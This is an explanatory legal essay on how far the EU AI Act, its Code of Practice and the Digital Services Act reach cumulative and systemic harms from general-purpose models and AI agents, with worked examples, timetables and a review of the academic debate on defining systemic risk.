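# How far risk-based AI regulation covers cumulative and systemic harms from general-purpose models and AI agents

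## Risk tiers, general-purpose models and kinds of harm

Risk-based AI regulation sorts AI systems into classes by the harm they could do and attaches heavier duties to the more dangerous classes. The most extensive example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. It covers companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Most of its text concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT.

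### From product safety to risk tiers

The method comes from product safety law. Before selling a medical device or a toy in the EU, a manufacturer must show that the product meets certain essential requirements, usually by following technical standards. This procedure is called conformity assessment. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, trace how the European Commission applied it to AI. In June 2019 an expert group convened by the Commission recommended a risk-based policy covering "both individual and societal risks". The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 adopted the risk-based approach and suggested prior conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but largely left out the group's advice on democracy and the rule of law. Smuha and Yeung object that this treats an AI system as a stand-alone product when it may work more like infrastructure. (Yeung sat on the expert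 group and Smuha coordinated it, so they have some stake in how its advice was treated.) The Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the final Act both kept the product-safety framework.

The two fields also share a measure of risk. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, gives the definition in the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023: the probability that a hazard causes harm, combined with the severity of that harm. The AI Act's version, on the European Commission's page for *Article 3*, is almost word for word the same. Neither text prescribes how to combine the two, but the usual reading is multiplication:

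risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

Suppose a surgical system fails in one operation out of 10,000, and each failure does €500,000 of damage. The expected harm is €50 per operation. Suppose also that a chatbot gives slightly bad advice in one conversation out of ten, costing the user 50 cents each time. Its expected harm is 5 cents per conversation, a thousand times less. But if the surgical system handles 2,000 operations a year and the chatbot a billion conversations, the expected yearly harm is €100,000 for the surgical system and €50 million for the chatbot. Which system is riskier therefore depends on whether one counts a single use or a whole year's use, and the definition of risk leaves that open. The European Parliament's 2023 text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, partly settled this by defining "significant risk" in part by how long the effects last and whether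 they can reach many people. The final Article 3 has no such definition.

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, which means using AI to rate people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting.

The next tier covers high-risk systems. A system can qualify as a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs a conformity assessment under listed EU laws, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. It can also qualify through a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and policing. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is the standard example. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk-management process, check the quality of their data, keep documentation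 and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it.

Some other systems carry only transparency duties. The maker of a chatbot, for instance, must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. The remaining systems, such as ordinary spam filters, count as minimal risk and carry no new duties, and this group is large. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, interprets this estimate as a reply to critics who feared overregulation.

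A system's tier depends mostly on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same text classifier is minimal-risk if the provider sells it for sorting newsletters and high-risk if the provider sells it for ranking applicants. Even if a use appears in Annex III, the provider can avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, though it must document and register that judgement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, likewise ties the idea of a "safety function", which brings many product components into the high-risk tier, to the purpose the provider has determined.

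### Why general-purpose models have their own chapter

Risk tiers work only if a system has a purpose to classify. The Commission drafted its 2021 proposal with narrow models in mind, each trained for a task such as classifying images, and expected their suppliers only to cooperate with the firms that built high-risk systems from them. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise case law and screen CVs. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that such a model is by definition not limited to one purpose, so its purpose cannot determine its risk category.

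Lawmakers took two years to act on this. Kutterer traces the debate through the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate under a presidency that rotates every six months. In 2021 the Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the law. In 2022 the French presidency included it, applying some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems used for high-risk purposes. The Council's position of December 2022, under the Czech presidency, kept that approach and postponed the details. It also let model providers avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their usage policies.

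OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November, six days before the Council settled that position, and by January the service had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Parliament was on a later schedule and had time to react. Its June 2023 text regulated the models themselves, whatever their use. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and also to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, resisted Parliament's approach that autumn. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

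The compromise sets two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most capable models, those that meet the Article 51 criteria for systemic risk, have further duties under Article 55. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out these further duties.

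### Models, systems and agents

The chapter depends on the distinction between a model and a system. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A system is what people use, and it combines a model with an interface, instructions, connections to data and anything else the product needs. OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose models, and ChatGPT is a system that runs on them.

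One product can involve several parties with different duties. Suppose a laboratory releases a general-purpose model, a software firm builds a CV-ranking tool on it, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire cashiers. The laboratory is the provider of the model. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and it is also a downstream provider under Article 3 because it has integrated a model into its product. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A cashier who asks a chatbot for help with the application letter is neither a provider nor a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer.

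An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, uses tools such as a web browser or an email account, and acts with little human supervision. An agent asked to fill a vacancy might write the advertisement, read the applications, reject most of them and book the interviews, without anyone approving each step. This is a working definition, because Article 3 does not define agents. Article 3 does define an AI system, and agents clearly fall under that definition, which allows for "varying levels of autonomy". The European Union's Digital Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in its codes for the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, but does not define it. It is harder to decide which tier an agent belongs in, since its purpose can be nearly as open as that of the underlying model.

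### The timetable

The Act's rules start to apply in stages, and the Digital Omnibus moved several of the dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for general-purpose model providers; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
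| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The postponement delays the high-risk duties for Annex III uses by sixteen months from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products by a year. The main reason was a lack of technical standards, without which providers have no settled way to show that they comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still preparing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, concluded that the postponement had only given the EU more time.

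As of December 2026, the prohibitions and the general-purpose duties are in force and enforceable, but the duties for high-risk systems, which make up most of the Act's substantive rules, are not. Even once those duties apply, a high-risk system already on the market is exempt until its provider changes the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in 2027 and never changes significantly could be used for years without ever becoming subject to the high-risk duties.

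### Four kinds of harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the Individual*, distinguished individual, collective and societal harm from AI, and argued that societal harm does not reduce to the other two. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) describes collective harm as the sum of individual harms to people who share a characteristic, such as skin colour. Societal harm goes beyond that sum, as when AI erodes the rule of law or deepens inequality. The scheme has no separate category for harm that grows with time and repetition, so it helps to work with four terms.

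- **Individual harm** befalls an identifiable person, as when someone faces prosecution because a biased facial recognition system picked out the wrong face.
- **Aggregate harm** consists of small harms to many people that are large in total: a pricing tool overcharges ten million customers by two euros each.
- **Cumulative harm** builds up through repeated use, or through several sources acting on the same people: over a year of daily conversations a user comes to depend on a companion chatbot, although no single conversation would strike anyone as harmful.
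- **Systemic harm** is damage to the working of a whole system, beyond the sum of individual losses: most lenders in a country adopt credit models with the same flaw, cut off the same borrowers in the same week, and the credit market seizes up.

The kinds overlap, and one product can cause all of them, but they differ in how well the formula of probability times severity fits them. Aggregate harm fits easily, because a regulator who knows the expected harm of one use can multiply it by the number of uses, provided the law allows the total to be considered. Multiplication fails for cumulative harm, because the effect of the hundredth conversation depends on the ninety-nine before it, and a test of one conversation may find almost no harm. Systemic harm depends on how the parts are connected, in this case on how many lenders use similar models, and a provider examining its own system may have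 no way of knowing that. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, covers a mixture of these harms, namely effects that come from lawful products and "materialise cumulatively through repetition and scale".

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the phrase "systemic risk" to finance, where economists studying the bank runs of the 1930s used it for the breakdown of an entire system rather than the failure of one part. The AI Act gives the phrase a narrower meaning. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. This restricts the source of the risk, but the effects can be broad. Recital 110, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks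 from General-Purpose AI* (2024), mentions major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. If the lenders in the example were running small, old credit-scoring models, the collapse would be a systemic harm in the ordinary sense but not a systemic risk under the Act.

Views differ on how far a law that sorts systems by intended purpose, and measures risk as probability times severity, can cover cumulative or systemic harms. One position is that the AI Act already covers them through its chapter on general-purpose models. Kutterer took a related view, calling that chapter an expansion of the risk-based approach rather than a departure from it. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act's definition of systemic risk is too narrow and should include collective harms and the interaction of many models. Smuha and Kommerskollegium see a deeper problem in the framework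 itself, which looks for harm to identifiable individuals and so misses harm that builds up across many lawful uses. Others would leave societal harm to other laws, such as those on platforms, employment, competition or elections, which is consistent with Raposo's complaint that the AI Act already overregulates high-risk systems.

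## The case that the AI Act already reaches systemic harm

Thousands of products may run on one general-purpose model, and a firm that builds one of them usually cannot see what the others are doing. The model's provider has a better view. Supporters of the AI Act can argue that its general-purpose chapter rightly requires the provider to look for risks to society as a whole, before release and for as long as the model stays on the market.

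In a July 2025 statement, the outside experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world". The statement appears on the *Safety & Security Chapter* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In its FAQ, the European Commission describes the Act as "flexible and future-proof" and takes the view that the Act's definitions already cover AI agents.

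### From the definition to the duties

Under Article 3(65), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page gives in full, a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
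3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products that use it and on to the public.

The Commission's case rests mainly on the second condition. It covers harm to society as a whole, so a regulator need not identify an injured person. The harm need not have happened yet. The definition also sets no time limit, so a slow loss of trust in the news could qualify, as could a sudden blackout.

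Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, supports this broad reading. The examples on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* page include bias that harms whole communities, disinformation that threatens democratic values, and an event that sets off a chain reaction across a city or a field of activity. Under the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

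Article 51 determines which models the chapter's heavier duties cover, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to qualify. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which regulators assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. According to the Commission's *Recital 111* page, this total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

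On the second route, the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts, that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the first group. Annex XIII, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, lists the criteria. They include the model's size, training data, computation, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and the tools it can use. They also include its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users. The Act presumes high reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

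The Commission describes this second route broadly. Its question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it is among the most advanced "or if it has an equivalent impact". On agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" when it designates a model.

Article 55 places four further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

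### Two models, one on each side of the threshold

A common estimate of the computation that goes into training a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose Model A has 200 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. That takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the threshold. Its only customers are 400 research institutes. Model B has 30 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Its provider uses it to run a companion app with 40 million users in the EU.

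Model A falls under the presumption, and its provider must notify the Commission. The provider can contest the classification only with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog that summarised the Commission's guidelines. Having few customers is therefore no defence. Model A stays in the class if it performs about as well as the leading models. If its developers trained it inefficiently and it performs like a much older model, the provider has a good argument against the classification.

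Model B can enter the class in two ways. The threshold creates a presumption but sets no minimum, so Model B qualifies on its capabilities if better training methods have brought it level with the leading models. If it is clearly weaker, the Commission can still designate it for its impact. Under Annex XIII, the presumption of high reach would apply if 12,000 European firms had registered to build products on Model B. The annex sets no number for end-users, so forty million consumers trigger no presumption, and the Commission would have to argue from the user figures and the other criteria.

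Even if the Commission designates Model B, Article 55 requires its provider to assess only systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Model B lacks those capabilities, so on a strict reading its provider would have no risks to which the duties apply.

The Commission has a reasonable argument that designation can bring a weaker model's risks into scope. Recital 111 treats significant market impact "due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and the words "or an impact" in Article 51 would otherwise be nearly pointless. This seems the more natural reading of Article 51, but it fits badly with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models (European Commission, 2025). Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh object to this restriction.

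The Code's drafters, who speak most highly of the framework, want the narrow reading and never meant it to cover Model B. They wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They also warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold and to confirm that the duties concern only risks from the frontier of capabilities.

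### How providers look for risks

Article 55 requires a provider to assess systemic risks but does not explain how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter adopts a general framework for managing risk, then fully assesses each model before release and again if something important changes.

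The signatory begins the assessment by looking for risks in two ways. The first is an open-ended search, in which it lists risks that the model might pose, using five broad types set out by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When drawing up the list, it must consider incidents, data from models already on the market, and information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

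The other track is a fixed list of four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as help with making a weapon;
- loss of control, where people can no longer oversee or correct a model;
- cyber offence, such as automated attacks on computer networks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Signatories would have to identify most of the wider harms through the open track. The fixed list doesn't cover millions of teenagers coming to depend on a chatbot for company, for example, unless the chatbot manipulates them. A signatory that finds this plausible can still identify it as a risk to public health or to society. Two of the Code's recitals help signatories assess such harms. Under one, they should consider current adoption rates and project future ones, so that the assessment accounts for the number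 of users. Under the other, they should consider the software into which others may foreseeably build the model, although the safety chapter covers models and not systems.

The Code goes further than the Act in some respects. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, found that the Act focuses relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive precautions against it. The Code's examples of safeguards include tools for whole populations of interacting agents, such as ways to identify them and special protocols for their communication.

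The weak point of the open track is that the company makes the first judgement about its own product. A company whose income grows with daily use would have to conclude that heavy daily use of its product endangers society. It must describe its search for risks to the AI Office, which can question the result.

### One risk from start to finish

Under the Code, a provider worried about harmful manipulation, such as its new model swaying a national election, would first write scenarios. In one, a campaign uses the model to run thousands of fake voter accounts on social media. In another, nobody misuses the model, but its answers to ordinary questions about the parties lean slightly to one side.

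The provider then gathers evidence from outside the model, such as published research, past incidents and interviews with people who might be affected. It also tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. It might run an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without the model, or simulate long conversations with voters. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that it can reveal behaviour nobody was looking for.

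From this the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm, either as a figure or just as a label such as "moderate". Suppose the tests suggest that one in 200 undecided voters would change their vote after asking the model about the election, and that 600,000 undecided voters will ask. That comes to 3,000 votes, enough to decide only a few elections. A test of a single conversation would barely detect this effect. The Code's method can therefore deal with aggregate harm if the provider chooses to multiply the effect per person by the number of people affected. Cumulative harm is harder to assess, because somebody would have to follow the same voters for months.

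The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four fixed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. One tier might be "persuades as well as a campaign leaflet" and the next "persuades better than a trained canvasser". The provider adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users get around the safeguards. For risks from the open track, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so signatories set their own limits and justify them to the AI Office.

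The provider can release the model if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict access or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or open access to a small group first. By release, it must normally give the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

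The provider's duties continue after release. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, unless it can show that little has changed. It must also monitor the model in use, including in any chatbot it runs itself. The Code suggests collecting complaints, watching public forums, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and working with outside researchers. This monitoring is probably the best answer to the criticism that the Act judges only single uses. A provider with a year of logs is better placed than anyone else to notice that its users are becoming dependent, though the Code lets it choose its monitoring methods.

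Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

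Mental health counts under the last heading. The provider must also include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. But the list consists of events, so a drift of three thousand voters towards one party would probably not fit anywhere on it. The AI Office would hear of the drift only if the provider detected it in its own monitoring and included it in a later report.

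### Openings elsewhere in the Act

The Act's clearest reference to cumulative harm is outside the general-purpose chapter. The Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's vulnerabilities, in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page adds that significant harm includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The prohibitions apply even if the provider did not intend the harm. They cover every AI system, whatever the size of its model, so they could apply to Model B's companion app without any designation.

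The Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability may also not cover a lonely adult who grows dependent on an honest and friendly chatbot, because there may be no manipulation and no vulnerability of the kind the Act lists (age, disability or a specific social or economic situation). The recital also excludes common and legitimate commercial practices, and a company could try to argue that daily reminders and rewards for regular use fall under that exception.

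Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III. Several of the criteria it must consider suit wider harms: how widely a system is used, whether the harm can affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group, and how hard the harm is to reverse. But the new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. Companionship is not one of those areas, so the EU would have to pass a new law to make companion chatbots high-risk as a category.

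Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must state how long and how often the deployer will use the system and which groups it is likely to affect, so it can take repeated use into account. A supermarket that uses a CV-ranking tool to hire cashiers would not normally have to do an assessment. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers would have to do one, but it would examine only its own lending. Even if most banks in the country relied on similar models, they would not have to mention this in their assessments. They send the results to the national authority, which could compare them, but Article 27 does not require it to. The Digital Omnibus reduced the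 work by letting deployers refer to a data-protection assessment they have already done.

### Grok and the ninth prohibition

Supporters of the Act can argue that lawmakers could later add whatever it now misses. Their best example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which runs inside the social network X and produced large numbers of sexualised images of people without their consent. Hacker and colleagues call this a "nearly perfect example" of a systemic risk that arises when a model becomes part of a platform.

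The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus did not change the list of prohibited practices. Several governments and groups in the European Parliament then pushed for a ban on intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final law includes such a ban, starting on 2 December 2026. Its recitals refer to "abuse at scale" and to apps that undress people in photographs, though they do not name Grok.

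The ban departs from the Act's usual reliance on intended purpose. It applies to systems intended to make such material, and also to systems where the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the design and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A company that sells a general image generator therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to instructions that mention only harmless uses. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had asked for reasonable safeguards with continuous monitoring while the text was under negotiation. Lawmakers could in principle use the same approach for other harms that a provider can foresee but does not intend.

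The ban on intimate images protects identifiable people, and each image visibly damages someone, so the harm it addresses is individual harm repeated many times. The ban on child abuse material also covers wholly synthetic images, and the European Union justified it partly by the risk that such systems make sexual violence against children seem normal. That is a harm to society, which can occur even if no single image contributes measurably to it.

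The way the ban was adopted is less reassuring. Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to review every year whether the list of prohibitions needs amending. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that lawmakers had rushed the new ban and bypassed this process. An amending law happened to be under negotiation when the scandal broke, which may not be the case when the next harm appears. The general-purpose chapter was already in force while Grok was producing the images, although the AI Office could not yet impose fines under it. Lawmakers nonetheless saw an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition", which suggests that they did not trust the chapter to deal with the problem.

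### Which provisions bind

The provisions differ a good deal in legal force:

| Provision | Who acts | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 duties | Providers of models in the systemic-risk class | Binding |
| Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Voluntary |
| Designation of a model for its impact | Commission | Optional |
| Change to the 10^25 threshold | Commission | Binding "when necessary" |
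| Recitals 29 and 110 | Courts and regulators | Help with interpretation only |
| New high-risk uses under Article 7 | Commission | Yearly review binding, additions optional |
| Article 27 assessments | Public bodies, banks and some others | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Ban on intimate images and child abuse material | Providers and deployers | Binding from 2 December 2026 |

Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to its opening page. The Omnibus recitals describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", and the amendment removed the Commission's power to approve them through a formal legal act. But a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. A frontier model provider that ignored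 risks to society entirely would be in breach whether or not it had signed. In practice, the dispute would be over how much assessment is enough, and the four fixed risks are much better specified for that purpose than any risk a provider might identify on the open track.

The binding duties on Model A already cover some systemic harms, but they leave most of the detail to its provider. For Model B, the only binding rules on harm to its users are the prohibitions and, if its provider offers it for a listed use, the high-risk duties. Any further duties depend on the Commission, which "may designate" a model under the text on myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4* page. That wording does not require the Commission to act, even if the app reaches 80 million people.

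## The case that the legal definition of systemic risk is too narrow

Hacker and colleagues want the law to regulate systemic risk, but they think the AI Act makes a conceptual error by tying that risk to the most advanced models. Its definition can exclude the model behind a companion app with 40 million users. They think the DSA, the EU's law on online platforms, identifies systemic risk better.

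### Systemic risk in finance

The concept of systemic risk entered banking policy around 1990. After the 2008 crisis, the EU defined it in law as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes an older definition by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, which adds that systemic risk shows up as correlation, with most or all parts of the system moving together.

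Correlation matters because it can make simultaneous failures far more likely. Suppose ten lenders each use a credit model that has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If the models fail independently, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten lenders use the same model, the chance is 1 in 100. Each lender faces a 1% risk in both cases and would report the same figure to its regulator. The expected number of failures is also the same, at one every ten years on average.

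Hacker and colleagues conclude from this literature that the danger comes from how the parts of a system interact. The AI Act starts from what a single model can do, which they argue contradicts decades of research.

Carey points out that the comparison with finance has limits. Banks endanger the financial system from within because they depend on one another, whereas a general-purpose model mostly endangers things outside itself, such as elections or equal treatment. Nobody has documented that kind of damage as thoroughly as the crash of 2008.

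### Four criteria and four levels

From definitions used in finance, nuclear safety, climate research and the study of complex systems, Hacker and colleagues draw four criteria for a systemic risk:

- scale: the harm affects a large part of a system;
- collective harm: the damage can exceed the sum of individual losses, as when an institution stops working;
- irreversibility: the damage may last a long time or be impossible to undo;
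- complexity: connections between the parts let a failure spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

Their "collective harm" is close to what Smuha calls "societal harm." None of the criteria is directly about repeated exposure, although Kasirzadeh has written elsewhere about risks that accumulate.

They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risks can arise. At the single-model level, hundreds of products depend on one model, so a bias in it affects hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. At the multi-model level, several models fail together because their developers used similar data or designs, as when trading systems all sell into a falling market. Model-platform risks arise when a platform spreads a model's output, as X did with Grok's. Model-institution risks arise when a public body or a bank builds a model into its decisions. For example, predictive policing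 software can carry past bias into decisions about where to send patrols.

A provider can study the single-model level on its own, and the duties in Article 55 suit that level reasonably well. If the ten lenders use separate models with the same flaw, they have a multi-model problem that no provider could discover by testing its own product.

### What "specific to" excludes

Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of the words "specific to" in Article 3(65).

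Read literally, the legal definition could cover only risks that the leading models pose and older models don't. Hardly any risk would then qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation campaigns.

They could also refer to the level of risk. A risk would qualify if its probability times its severity were significantly higher for the leading models than for weaker ones. For example, many models can provide some information about dangerous chemistry, but a leading model may give an attacker much more help. This reading fits the Act's general definition of risk and Recital 110, under which systemic risks grow with capabilities.

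The widest reading would require only that the leading models have the relevant capability, even if other models have it too. Writing fluent text would count, and so would the errors and prejudices that come with it. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this reading, but they concede that the law favors a narrower one. The Act uses benchmarks and training computation to identify high-impact capabilities, a method that would make little sense for abilities that nearly every model has. The Commission takes the same view in its guidelines. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the second reading, about the level of risk, prevails.

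That reading can produce odd results. Suppose an older model gives dangerous medical advice in 4 of every 10,000 answers and the newest model does so in 3. If people ask the newest model a billion health questions a year, it gives 300,000 dangerous answers, but the risk is still not systemic because the older model's rate is higher.

A defender of the Act could object that this compares the models answer by answer. If the older model receives only a million questions a year, it gives 400 dangerous answers, and the newest model is by far the greater risk. The Act's definition of risk does not specify whether to compare single uses or totals, and which model counts as the greater risk depends on that choice.

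Hacker and colleagues would also narrow the class of systemic-risk models in one respect. They argue that advanced capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for inclusion, so a leading model with near-perfect safeguards would fall outside the class. Under the Commission's guidelines, those safeguards would not exempt it.

### A moving frontier and the Union market

The most advanced models set the standard for high-impact capabilities, so a model can stop meeting it without changing. A model that leads the field in 2025 with 100 million users could be far behind its rivals by 2027. Even if it kept the same users and the same biases, its risks would no longer be specific to the frontier. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem" and add that if progress stalled, it would become unclear which models count as the most advanced. Carey describes the definition as recursive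 and notes that regulators can apply it only by looking back at earlier models.

The computation threshold makes this less of a problem in practice. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train stays above that number however old it gets, and its provider has to argue for its removal from the class. But if the Commission raises the threshold, a group of older models could lose the presumption at once, however many users they have.

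Article 3(65) also requires a significant impact on the "Union market". Hacker and colleagues see two ways to read this. The narrower reading covers only economic effects, which would fit the Act's main legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise rules for the internal market. Damage to democracy or personal dignity would then count only if someone could trace it to trade or employment. Hacker and colleagues prefer a wider reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes the market possible. They suggest confirming this reading in guidelines or a new recital for now, and deleting the market condition in the long run.

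Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, doubts that the AI Act's market-impact condition makes much difference. The DSA rests on the same power to harmonise the market, and it covers risks to elections and public health without mentioning market impact. Palumbo therefore thinks the two laws may protect the same interests in practice.

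### How the DSA treats systemic risk

Under the DSA, the Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, take measures against them and pay for an independent audit. It must also give researchers access to some of its data, publish a record of its advertisements and offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling.

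The DSA has no definition of systemic risk. Instead, Article 34 lists four groups of risks that companies must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and consumer protection;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

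The last group comes close to covering cumulative harm, because a recital extends it to behavioural addiction. A social network with 50 million EU users must therefore consider whether its design is addictive. The companion app does not have to, because the DSA does not cover AI models outside platforms and search engines. Even if the DSA did cover the app, its 40 million users would put it below the threshold.

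Amazon challenged these rules before the General Court in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025). It argued that online marketplaces cannot cause systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not depend on one another and so do not form a system. The court disagreed, reasoning that the DSA is meant to reduce risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and that an independent marketplace can pose such risks.

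Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, reads the judgment as a rejection of the analogy with finance. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, considers that reading too strong. In his view, the court decided only that systemic risk under the DSA does not require interconnection. The DSA still resembles banking supervision in that it puts heavier duties on the largest firms and tries to prevent harm. Stanescu also notes that the court did not decide whether the DSA's list of risks is exhaustive.

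The judgment only partly supports Hacker and colleagues. It confirms that EU law can treat a risk as systemic because of the number of people exposed, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. But complexity, the criterion they took most directly from finance, is not a requirement under the DSA, the law they hold up as the better model. The Commission won the case but has appealed because it thinks the judges should not have let Amazon challenge some of the DSA's provisions in this way, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

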